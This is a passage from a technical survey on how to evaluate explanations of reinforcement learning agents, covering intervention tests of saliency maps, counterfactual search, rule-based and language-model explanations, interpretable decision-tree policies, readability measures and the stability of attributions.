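Two of those three came from Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of enemies upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They ran it several times, and it mostly died of suffocation.

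Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. A testable version would be that the agent fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same place. Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in certain behaviour.

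### Interventions in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested claims in this form using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers move objects directly. The game then draws the new screen itself, so it looks like a normal frame, unlike a screen with a blurred or blacked-out patch.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel, which is a gap through the whole wall of bricks, lets the ball bounce around behind the wall and score quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, so people have inferred that agents aim for it. If they do, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, it became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. The paddle had been on the right, which might have explained the difference, but the bright area still did not move with the tunnel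 when the ball and paddle were moved to the far left. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

However, this experiment tested the maps, not whether the agent aims the ball at the tunnel. A direct test would be to move the tunnel in many saved states, let the agent play on, and count how often it sends the ball through. The agent might do so often even though its maps failed this experiment.

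The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the agent's figure, so Atrey and colleagues altered it in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the brightness of the score stayed much the same. They conclude that salience does not determine behaviour. The result also partly supports the maps, since the agent did depend on a display that has no role in the rules. But the maps did not show which changes to the display would reduce the reward most.

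The paper's text says that changes in reward and in object salience were significantly correlated for only one of the four alterations. Its table shows three significant correlations, the largest of which is only 0.27.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. For maps made by blurring small patches of the screen, the appendix shows this pattern in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern was undetectable for four of them and weak for the fifth. Distance and salience may therefore be correlated in play without one causing the other. The p-values imply that each of the four undetectable results rests on about 200 altered positions or fewer, so small effects remain possible.

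Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior, not for explaining it. Their experiments covered only two games and one type of agent, which is too little to show that maps always mislead. The experiments do show that a map can suggest a claim worth testing but cannot confirm it.

### Searching every nearby state

An evaluator who chooses edits by hand may miss the ones that matter. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) checks all small edits systematically. The method needs a state made up of separate factors. In the game Taxi, for example, these are the taxi's row and column on a 5 by 5 grid, the passenger's location (one of four landmarks, or inside the taxi) and the destination, giving 500 combinations.

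The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of other factors that differ.

Moving the taxi two rows and changing the destination is therefore a distance of 3. STACHE starts from the state to be explained and runs the agent on every state at distance 1. If the action stays the same in a state, the search continues to that state's neighbours. If the action changes, STACHE records the state and doesn't search beyond it. This finds the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the starting point where the agent takes the same action, and the minimal counterfactuals, which are the closest states where it takes a different action.

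Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a DQN agent at three stages of training. In a state where the taxi was on the same square as a waiting passenger, the untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked the passenger up, with a region of three states that differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should.

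In another state, the taxi has to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent drove north, and its region contained only that one state. The fully trained agent drove south, and its region contained 125 states. A small region can mean either precision or confusion, so its size alone does not show whether the agent has learned the right thing.

STACHE avoids a surrogate's errors because it does not fit a model. It lists states in which the agent actually chose the same action. But a person still has to interpret the list, and can make mistakes in doing so. For example, a reader might summarise the 125 states as "in these squares the agent drives south, wherever the passenger and destination are". That cannot be exactly right, because there are 20 combinations of passenger and destination locations, and 125 is not a multiple of 20.

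The method works only if the agent always takes the same action in the same state and the factors change in steps. An Atari state of four stacked frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, has 28,224 pixel values. Up to about 56,000 states differ from it by one shade in one pixel value, and about 1.6 billion are two such changes away. None of these changes would mean anything to a reader. A continuous quantity such as speed has no smallest change, so the evaluator has to pick a step size and could miss a change of action between two steps. The result also depends on the choice of factors, because moving a passenger across the map counts the same as moving the taxi by one square. A shorter version of the search stops at the nearest counterfactuals, which helps with large regions but not with unsuitable factors. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026),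 researchers have so far used counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

### Turning text into rules

A textual explanation has to be specific before anyone can test it. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) generate sentences that convert easily into rules. For one of their agents, which tilts mobile-phone antennas, the system can list the conditions under which the agent tilts an antenna up, such as low interference together with a weak signal, and give the percentage of cases for each.

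The system sorts each quantity into levels such as low, medium and high, groups similar recorded states, and looks for conditions that the states in each group share. It then writes the sentence from a fixed template. When language models wrote the sentence instead, they left out information and made mistakes.

To score the text, they turn each condition into a rule. If the same condition appears under several actions, they use the action the agent took most often. If a state fits no condition, they use the nearest one. They then count the conditions, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that fit none. They also measure how often the rules match the agent and how much reward is earned when the rules control the system. The scores partly reflect the conversion, since a reader is unlikely to work out the nearest condition for a state that fits none.

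The antenna results show the same conflict between agreement and reward that affects decision trees. Hayes and Shah published an older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), in 2017.

| Source of the rules | Agreement with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| APE, two levels | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| New method, six levels, tuned for agreement | 80.2% | 10.10 |
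| The agent itself | | 11.08 |

The rules that matched the agent least earned 98 per cent of its reward, while those that matched it most earned 91 per cent. On cart-pole, two-level rules matched the agent 73 per cent of the time on average but earned only about 17 per cent of the highest reward recorded on that task.

Terra and colleagues calculated agreement on the same recordings they used to write the explanations, so some of it may be memorisation. Recordings also cannot show whether the agent tilts the antenna because interference is low or the two merely occur together. An experimenter could test this by taking a state where the text predicts an upward tilt, raising only the interference, and running the agent on the changed state.

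### Language models as explainers

Free-form explanations from a language model are harder to test, because the model may describe the game accurately without having any information about the agent. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested how accurately three models answered questions about the game itself. The questions covered seven small environments and included which action is best and whether a state is a dead end. Checked against exact calculations, the models scored 0.85, 0.70 and 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. A model that fails such questions is unlikely to explain decisions well, but one that passes may still describe what a perfect player would do rather than what this agent does.

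A language model can also give an empty explanation by restating the agent's action. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) guards against this by hiding the action from the model that writes the explanation.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark that tests knowledge of the particular agent. It uses three DQN agents trained with different rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft: Diamond Seeker pursues diamonds, Item Hoarder collects as much as it can, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of these agents may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain their actions.

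Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a state and a question. Ten of the questions are about why the agent does something, such as crafting a pickaxe instead of a sword. Eleven are about what would happen if something changed, ten are about when the agent would take a certain action, such as sleeping, and ten are about its plans.

The benchmark scores an explanation by having a language model read it and write five predictions. Each consists of a claim, an edit to the state and the action the agent should then take. For example, the edit might put grass on a certain square and set the agent's wood to 6, and the predicted action might be to move left. The benchmark then makes each edit, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions, so the language model does not judge the results.

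Kim and colleagues also propose FAX, a method for writing explanations. A language model gathers evidence about the agent with several tools and writes a draft. It then breaks the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the state or searching for counterfactuals, with up to three tests per claim. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the model can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It drops or rewrites claims that fail. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each kind of question, averaged over three runs.

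| Explanation | Why | What if | When | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results shown directly | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| FAX's draft, unchecked | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| FAX's draft, revised after reflection | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
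| FAX with claim checking | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In the reflection version, the model reconsidered and rewrote its draft without running any tests, which did not help. Its score of 0.18 should be compared with FAX's 0.40, because both come from the same separate round of scoring. FAX scored higher in 34 of the 41 scenarios and lower in four. The gain evidently comes from running the agent rather than from rewriting, although Kim and colleagues did not test a version that ran the agent equally often without aiming at particular claims.

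Separate ratings of fluency and relevance did not show the difference. The language model without tools scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, about the same as FAX, even though most of the predictions drawn from its explanations were wrong.

Even with claim checking, more than half the predictions fail. The 0.46 is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the agent's action will stay the same after the edit. That guess could score well if most edits don't change the action. Another concern is that FAX's explanations can include the results of its own tests, and the scoring model may then propose the same edits. In a companion test on data tables, Kim and colleagues gave less credit to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they don't describe doing so for Crafter.

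The score also depends on the model that generates the predictions. With a smaller model, FAX's score fell to 0.28, though it was still the highest. No human readers took part. FAX used about 39,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 15,000 for the unchecked draft.

The companion test shows why the benchmark needs unusual agents. It used classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70, apparently because it could predict what such classifiers do. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important input. FAX scored 0.71, while the score of the model without tools fell to 0.60 according to one table and 0.68 according to the text.

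### Edited states that never occur

An intervention may produce a state the agent never encounters, and its response there may be irrelevant. Only 404 of Taxi's 500 states can occur. In states where the trained taxi picked up its passenger, it chose the same action for three of the four possible destinations. The exception was most likely the landmark where the passenger was waiting, and the agent never has to choose an action when the passenger is waiting at the destination. A strict test would reject the claim that the destination does not affect the pick-up, even though the claim holds whenever the agent plays.

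Impossible states are a more serious problem for some claims than for others. For a claim about normal play, the evaluator should use only states that can occur, either finding similar states in recordings or checking that the agent can reach them. Saulières describes a method called RACCER that finds a sequence of actions leading to the counterfactual state, which shows that it is reachable. But the evaluator may need to test impossible combinations of values when the claim is about how a controller would respond to a faulty sensor.

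Edits can also change more than the evaluator intends. Atrey and colleagues call such edits "fat-hand" interventions and give the example of teleporting the agent, which changes its distance to everything else. If the agent's action then changes, the evaluator cannot tell which distance caused it. Under FAX, tests with invalid edits should count as inconclusive, a sensible rule for any intervention.

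### Explanations that claim little

The other objection is that cautious explanations are easier to confirm. "The agent sleeps when its energy is almost gone" may pass every test and still reveal little about the agent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring allows this, because each explanation determines its own tests. They suggest reading the score alongside a rating of informativeness. But another language model gives that rating from the text alone and is told to ignore whether the text is correct. The explainer without tools got 0.85 on this rating.

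Research on language models that explain their own answers offers a better approach. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures precision and generality separately. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) define precision as the share of an explanation's implied predictions that hold. They define generality as 1 minus the average similarity between the inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction. Explanations of news summaries scored 0.81 to 0.89 for precision and about 0.5 for generality, while explanations of medical suggestions scored 0.51 to 0.59 for precision and 0.20 to 0.26 for generality. This shows that narrower explanations are not always more precise. However, the two tasks are too different to show what happens when one explanation is made more cautious.

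For agents, the simplest remedy is to choose a set of edited states in advance and test every explanation on it. Kim and colleagues suggest adding such a set to their benchmark. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), another study of language models, adds a useful baseline by having the predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it.

Suppose there are 100 edited states, and a reader without an explanation guesses that the agent will do the same as before, which is right half the time. Explanation A lets the reader predict the action in 10 states, and 9 of those predictions are right. Explanation B lets the reader predict it in 80, and 60 are right. A has the higher precision, at 90 per cent against 75. But if the reader keeps guessing in the remaining states and is still right half the time, A leads to 9 + 45 = 54 correct predictions and B to 60 + 10 = 70. Without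 an explanation the reader would get 50 right, so A adds 4 correct predictions and B adds 20.

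## Policies that are readable by design and how readability is checked

A readable policy that controls the paddle in Pong is its own explanation, so its fidelity is perfect by design. An evaluator must still check how much return the policy achieves, whether people can understand it, and whether its inputs mean what their names suggest.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) compares the reward of the trained model with that of the tree a person would read. On LunarLander, the neural network averaged 256 in validation, but trees of up to eight levels distilled from it averaged −150 in tests. The paper's method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly, so no information can be lost in a conversion. Its LunarLander score still fell from −9 in validation to −57 in tests, which must be due to chance or to the use of validation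 scores to choose the settings.

Marton and colleagues summarise these gaps with Cohen's d, the difference in reward divided by its spread. SYMPOL's average over five tasks is close to zero (−0.019) because positive values on three other tasks offset the −1.04 on Mountain Car.

### Building a tree by asking questions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) turns building a decision tree into a reinforcement learning task. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The method adds questions to the actions the agent can take.

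At the start of each decision, the agent's only information is that every feature lies between 0 and 1. It can take a small penalty to test whether, say, the ball's height is above 0.5. If it is, the range for the height narrows to between 0.5 and 1. The agent can then run another test or move the paddle. After a move, the game advances and all the ranges reset.

The policy's only input is these ranges, so the same answers always lead to the same next question or move, as in a decision tree. To write out the tree, the researchers query the trained network with the starting ranges, then with the ranges that follow each possible answer, until every branch ends in a move. The finished tree behaves exactly like the network and can replace it.

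One of Topin and colleagues' test tasks shows why copying an expert can be a mistake. A car drives along a three-lane road. The first lane is smooth but gives 10 per cent less reward, and each pothole in the other two takes away 5 points. A large tree can avoid the potholes by changing lanes at the right positions, but a small one does better to stay in the smooth lane. When they limited the tree's depth, their method chose the smooth lane. VIPER did badly because it kept imitating an expert that dodged potholes. They designed the task to produce this problem, so it does not show how common the problem is. On cart-pole, the two methods scored about the same.

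The method is hard to train. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tried it on toy classification problems with 16 points and two features, which a two-level tree can solve perfectly. Neither of the two learning algorithms they tested consistently found the best tree. The policy has to act without seeing the full state, which makes learning difficult. By replacing parts of the algorithm with exact calculations, they traced the failure mainly to the use of neural networks to approximate the policy and its Q-values. They found an efficient alternative for classification, but it does not cover tasks where actions affect later states.

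### Provably best trees for small problems

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, used mathematical optimisation instead of learning. Their method, OMDT, works with x(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. It maximises the total reward,

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

while requiring the visits to every state to add up:

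Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

The left side counts departures from s. The right side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted arrivals from other states. Additional binary variables specify the feature and threshold for each question and the action for each leaf, and force x to zero for any action the tree does not select.

As the solver searches for better trees, it also lowers an upper bound on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. When the reward of the best tree found so far reaches that bound, the solver has proved that no tree of that size can achieve more.

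Vos and Verwer tested trees with at most seven questions on 13 tasks. They report that OMDT won on 11 after two hours, but their figures show eight wins over VIPER, three ties and two losses. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, OMDT's trees scored close to 1 on eight tasks. In the largest version of Frozen Lake, a slippery 12 by 12 grid with holes, OMDT scored 0.68 and VIPER 0.19. VIPER had used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's moves in a part of the grid that its own tree never reached.

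OMDT needs the exact probability of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator. OMDT also slows down as the number of states grows. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, it scored 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER scored 0.80 after about 21 seconds.

In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) broke the optimisation into smaller steps and applied it to tasks with up to 7,958 states. They write that SPOT consistently outperforms OMDT when it starts from a tree that OMDT found in five minutes. But in their results, this version beat a one-hour OMDT run on five of nine tasks, tied on one and lost on three.

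### Training a tree with gradients

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights. This method does not work directly on a decision tree, because a small change in a threshold usually changes no decision and occasionally flips one.

SYMPOL avoids this problem by storing a score and a threshold for every feature at every node. To choose an action, each node uses only its highest-scoring feature and outputs yes or no. During learning, SYMPOL calculates the adjustments as if these outputs had not been rounded to yes or no. The policy is therefore an ordinary decision tree throughout training. A neural network estimates state values during training, but readers don't need to interpret it because it does not choose actions.

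The table shows average test returns over five training runs with five episodes each. Higher is better, including where the numbers are negative.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | Distilled tree, up to 8 levels | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
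| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Average number of nodes | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | |

VIPER scored about the same as the distilled trees on the three tasks where it applies. SYMPOL scored much higher than the distilled trees on LunarLander and Pendulum, but its LunarLander score was far below the 200 that counts as solving the task. Larger distilled trees can do much better. Ringer and Tokic's trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, averaged 233 on LunarLander and −207 on Pendulum. The evidence therefore favours direct training only when the tree has to be small.

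Trees suit some tasks better than others. In a grid world where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL averaged 0.953, compared with 0.799 for the eight-level distilled trees and 0.760 for the network. Decisions in this task depend on what occupies particular squares, which a tree can test directly.

### Replacing the network or keeping it

The main argument for a readable policy is that people can find faults by reading it. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree on a grid where the agent must get past lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. The tree solved the task every time, but its tests concerned only keeping an empty square on the agent's left and not stepping into lava, which showed that it had learned to follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree identified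 the goal and solved those layouts too.

Neural networks trained on the original grid failed in the same way, and nothing in their weights revealed the fault. But moving the goal would have exposed it in a network too, so reading the tree mainly helped the researchers see which test to run.

People can also repair a readable policy without retraining it. In Seaquest, agents earn points for shooting enemies but not for bringing rescued divers to the surface. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues added one line to a tree policy, telling the submarine to go up when it had a diver. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent. Any safety proof about such a tree also applies directly to the controller.

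The main argument for keeping the network is performance. The same 2024 study found no tree with 64 questions or fewer that matched the network on Tennis, and its trees failed to control two simulated walking robots. A replacement is also a new policy, with its own faults and no operating record. It doesn't explain what the old network did, so someone investigating an accident that the old network caused would still need an explanation of that network.

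OMDT's small trees were nearly optimal on most of its tasks, so readability does not necessarily reduce performance much. Before deployment, it is worth training a readable policy and comparing its return with the network's on the same new episodes. If the difference is acceptable and people can follow the policy, there is little reason to deploy the network. If the difference is too large, the network needs the tests for post-hoc explanations.

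### Where the opacity returns

A tree is only as readable as the quantities it tests. For this reason, the definition of interpretability in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) excludes complex input variables. The trees of Qian and colleagues test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the game screen. A rule such as "if feature 7 is above 0.3, go left" is easy to follow, but the reader can't tell from it what on the screen made the agent go left.

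Combining features in a single question also makes a tree harder to read. Marton and colleagues compare two trees for CartPole. The first question in SYMPOL's tree is whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. The first node of a soft tree instead computes

σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99),

where σ squeezes the result into a probability. The soft tree then follows both branches at once and weights their answers by these probabilities, so a reader cannot trace a single path.

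Even a familiar name can mislead a reader. The line added to the Seaquest tree checks whether there is a diver at all by testing whether "diver_0.x" is greater than 0, presumably because the coordinate is zero when there is none. Someone reading the line literally would think it tests the diver's horizontal position.

Kohler and colleagues read the named features, such as the positions of objects, from the Atari game's memory, which is very reliable. A system that has only a camera or a screen image needs an object detector, which is usually another neural network. Suppose a Pong tree moves the paddle up when the ball is above the middle of the paddle, and the detector places the ball 5 pixels too high. When the ball is 3 pixels below the middle, the detector places it 2 pixels above, so the tree moves the paddle up. The tree's explanation, that the ball is above the middle of the paddle,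 is then false, even though the tree applied its rule correctly.

A detector can also leave out information the agent needs. Kohler and colleagues point out that a Seaquest agent cannot learn to respond to its oxygen level if the features omit it, and that some detectors treat the walls in Ms. Pacman as background. Someone reading the tree could not notice such an omission.

An evaluator can test the features separately from the tree. Moving one object in the game should change that object's detected coordinates by the right amount and leave the other objects' coordinates unchanged. The evaluator can then run the tree on both the true and the detected coordinates and count how often the two actions differ. Average detector error is less informative, because a large error may not affect the action, while a tiny one near a threshold may change it.

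### Kohler and colleagues' 40,000 policies

The number of leaves in a decision tree can't be used to compare its readability with that of a formula or a small neural network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measures that would work for all three.

They distilled trained networks for 16 tasks into 15 kinds of policy. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object coordinates as inputs. One kind of policy was linear, five were ordinary trees with 4 to 128 nodes, five were oblique trees, which can combine features in a single test, and four were small neural networks. Repeating this with different imitation methods and amounts of data produced about 35,000 policies for the control problems, 5,000 for the robots and 400 for the Atari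 games.

Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on the control problems and the robots. On the Atari games, VIPER's weighted version of DAgger did better than plain DAgger, the only other method tested there, with five repetitions of each. Kohler and colleagues did not run the weighted version on the robots because the robots' networks were incompatible with it. The distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on the control problems, but on average did much worse than them on the robots and Atari games.

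The measures of readability are based on simulatability, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton divided into how hard it is to work out one action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. In a balanced tree with 127 questions, working out an action takes only seven answers, but reading the whole policy is much harder because it involves all 127 questions. Kohler and colleagues used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the difficulty of working out one action, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the difficulty of reading the whole policy.

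Both depend on how the program is written. In the 2024 study, trees with 64 questions took 236 microseconds per action when run with a standard software library and 79 microseconds as plain Python programs. The policies were the same, so the difference had nothing to do with readability. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as a plain program that performs one simple operation after another, a step they call unfolding. Without this step, policies of the same kind got almost the same scores whatever their size.

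Their example is a linear policy for Mountain Car, with position x and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. Both times, it pushes the car the way it is already going. SYMPOL's tree for the continuous version of the task follows the same main rule, which a reader can see in the tree as a test of the velocity's sign. Working out each action from the formulas takes six multiplications.

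On the control problems, trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by time, but some networks were more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by size.

No kind of policy had the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong, whichever measure the researchers used. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. On Seaquest, which has 180 input features, none of the distilled policies reached the score that counted as solving the game. The number of input features was the best predictor of how long the successful policies took to choose an action, though this result is rough because it is based on only 16 tasks.

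### Whether the measures match what people can do

Kohler and colleagues compared their measures with earlier user studies rather than testing them on people. Those studies had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The time measure agrees with the studies, while the size measure agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. This agreement is weak support for the measures, because almost any result would have matched either the studies or Lipton's argument.

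They also checked the measures against the time a program needs to prove properties of a policy. That proof time rose as policies became larger and slower. They ran this check only for neural networks, since trees require different software.

These measures can misjudge how readable a program is. A computer multiplies two decimals about as quickly as it compares them, but a person takes longer to multiply them. Renaming "s[3]" as "pole_velocity" makes a program easier to read, yet it adds bytes and leaves the running time almost unchanged. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that counting leaves has a similar weakness.

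A policy can still be too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal say their decision trees for drones, which have about 1,800 questions each, provide an interpretable audit trail because the distance to the nearest target appears in 18 per cent of the questions and other familiar quantities are also common. These frequencies show which quantities the trees use most often, but not what a drone will do.

Direct evidence from people is limited. In the 2024 study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of readable Pong policy and gave the tree programs the highest scores for explainability, interpretability and trust. These scores are opinions, and the participants did not have to predict anything.

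*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) used a stricter test. It gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree and states from Ms. Pacman, and asked them to work out the tree's action in four trials. Qian and colleagues adopted a similar task. Such tasks measure simulatability directly, but a participant given the value of "feature 7" can follow the branches to the right action without knowing what the feature means.

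Small trees don't guarantee a correct reading either. Xiong and colleagues describe an eight-leaf tree for a game in which a tiger chases an antelope around a 5 by 5 grid. According to their summary, the tiger moves up in open areas when it is below its prey. But the condition they give tests only whether the tiger is in the bottom two rows. If the tiger is in the second row from the bottom and the antelope is directly beneath it, the tiger will move up, away from the antelope.

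A better test would ask for single actions and also include questions that require understanding the whole policy, such as "does the tiger ever move away from the antelope?" Participants should see the game screen as well as the feature values, and some should be non-specialists. If the test covers trees, formulas and small networks of several sizes, the evaluator can also check whether running time and size in bytes predict how quickly and accurately people answer.

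## Checking that an explanation comes out the same when repeated

If a second run of the same method on the same agent highlights different features or produces a different tree, the first result was partly due to chance. An evaluator can repeat an explanation in three ways within a single game, and a change in the explanation means something different in each case.

The evaluator can rerun the explanation method on the same agent and states, changing only the random numbers it uses. Any difference between the explanations then comes from the method.

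The evaluator can compare the explanations for two nearly identical states, such as two Pong states in which the ball's position differs by one pixel. If the agent responds to both states in the same way, the explanations should be similar. But if that pixel moves the ball from just above the middle of the paddle to just below it, and the agent reverses direction, the explanation should change.

The evaluator can also train several agents from different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the random choices during training, and then explain each agent. The explanations may be correct even if they differ, because the agents themselves may differ. For example, one Pong agent may rely on the opponent's paddle while another ignores it.

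### Comparing two attributions

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi. They ranked the ten quantities in the taxi's state by how strongly a small change in each would alter a network's output. These are the rankings for three of the networks:

| Quantity | Network 15 | Network 1 | Network 41 |
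|---|---|---|---|
| Episode finished | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Taxi's x position | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Taxi's y position | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Passenger on board | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destination's y position | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Passenger's y position | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Destination's x position | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Passenger's x position | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole rankings. For n quantities whose ranks differ by d,

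ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For networks 15 and 1, the squared differences in rank add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/990 = 0.89. For networks 15 and 41, they add up to 12, which gives 0.93.

Top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest-ranked features two lists share. This measure reverses the comparison, since networks 15 and 1 have the same top three features, while 15 and 41 share only two of three. Top-k overlap better suits a reader who will look only at the top few features, because a rank correlation gives a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the top.

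Some studies instead report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of features in either list that appear in both. Two top-ten lists with five features in common have a Jaccard distance of 1 − 5/15, or 67 per cent, although only half of each list differs.

For more than two reruns, *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which reaches 1 when all the rankings are identical. For m unrelated rankings, W averages 1/m, so a W of 0.5 is no better than chance with two reruns but indicates real agreement with ten. Top-k overlap also has a chance level, which is k²/n for n features. Two random saliency maps of an 84 by 84 screen share on average one of their top 84 pixels.

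### Rerunning the method on the same agent

Occlusion, SARFA and plain gradients involve no random choices, so they give the same explanation every time and this check is uninformative for them. The check is useful for methods such as RISE and LIME, which hide random parts of the screen. According to *BayLIME*, LIME gives inconsistent explanations because each run fits its simple model to a different random sample of altered inputs. *SAM* (2020) also found that LIME's maps for image classifiers often changed with the random seed. Both results come from classifiers, but LIME draws its samples the same way for an agent.

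The remedy is to use more samples until reruns agree. Each sample requires one run of the network, which takes little compute for a small Atari agent and a lot for a large model.

### Explaining nearly identical states

Here there are direct measurements on reinforcement learning agents. Xiong and colleagues included a stability score in their benchmark, called relative input stability. It divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the state:

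RIS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε),

where x is the original state, x′ a slightly altered one, and e and e′ their explanations. The outer maximum runs over the altered states, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better. If the ball's height goes from 100 to 101 and its attribution from 0.50 to 0.55, a 1 per cent change in the state has produced a 10 per cent change in the explanation, and the score is 10.

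On Pong, DeepSHAP's stability score was 0.044 and GradientSHAP's was 5.490, about 125 times as much. Both methods estimate Shapley values using the network's internal calculations, and their fidelity scores were nearly the same (0.111 and 0.114) when Xiong and colleagues blacked out the pixels each method ranked highest. All the methods had similar scores on that test on Pong, so it is weak evidence that these two are equally faithful. But the results do show that methods with similar fidelity scores can have very different stability scores.

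Part of the gap may come from GradientSHAP's random sampling, which can change the explanation even when the state stays the same. Evaluators should fix the method's random seed, or first use the previous check to measure how much the explanation varies for an unchanged state.

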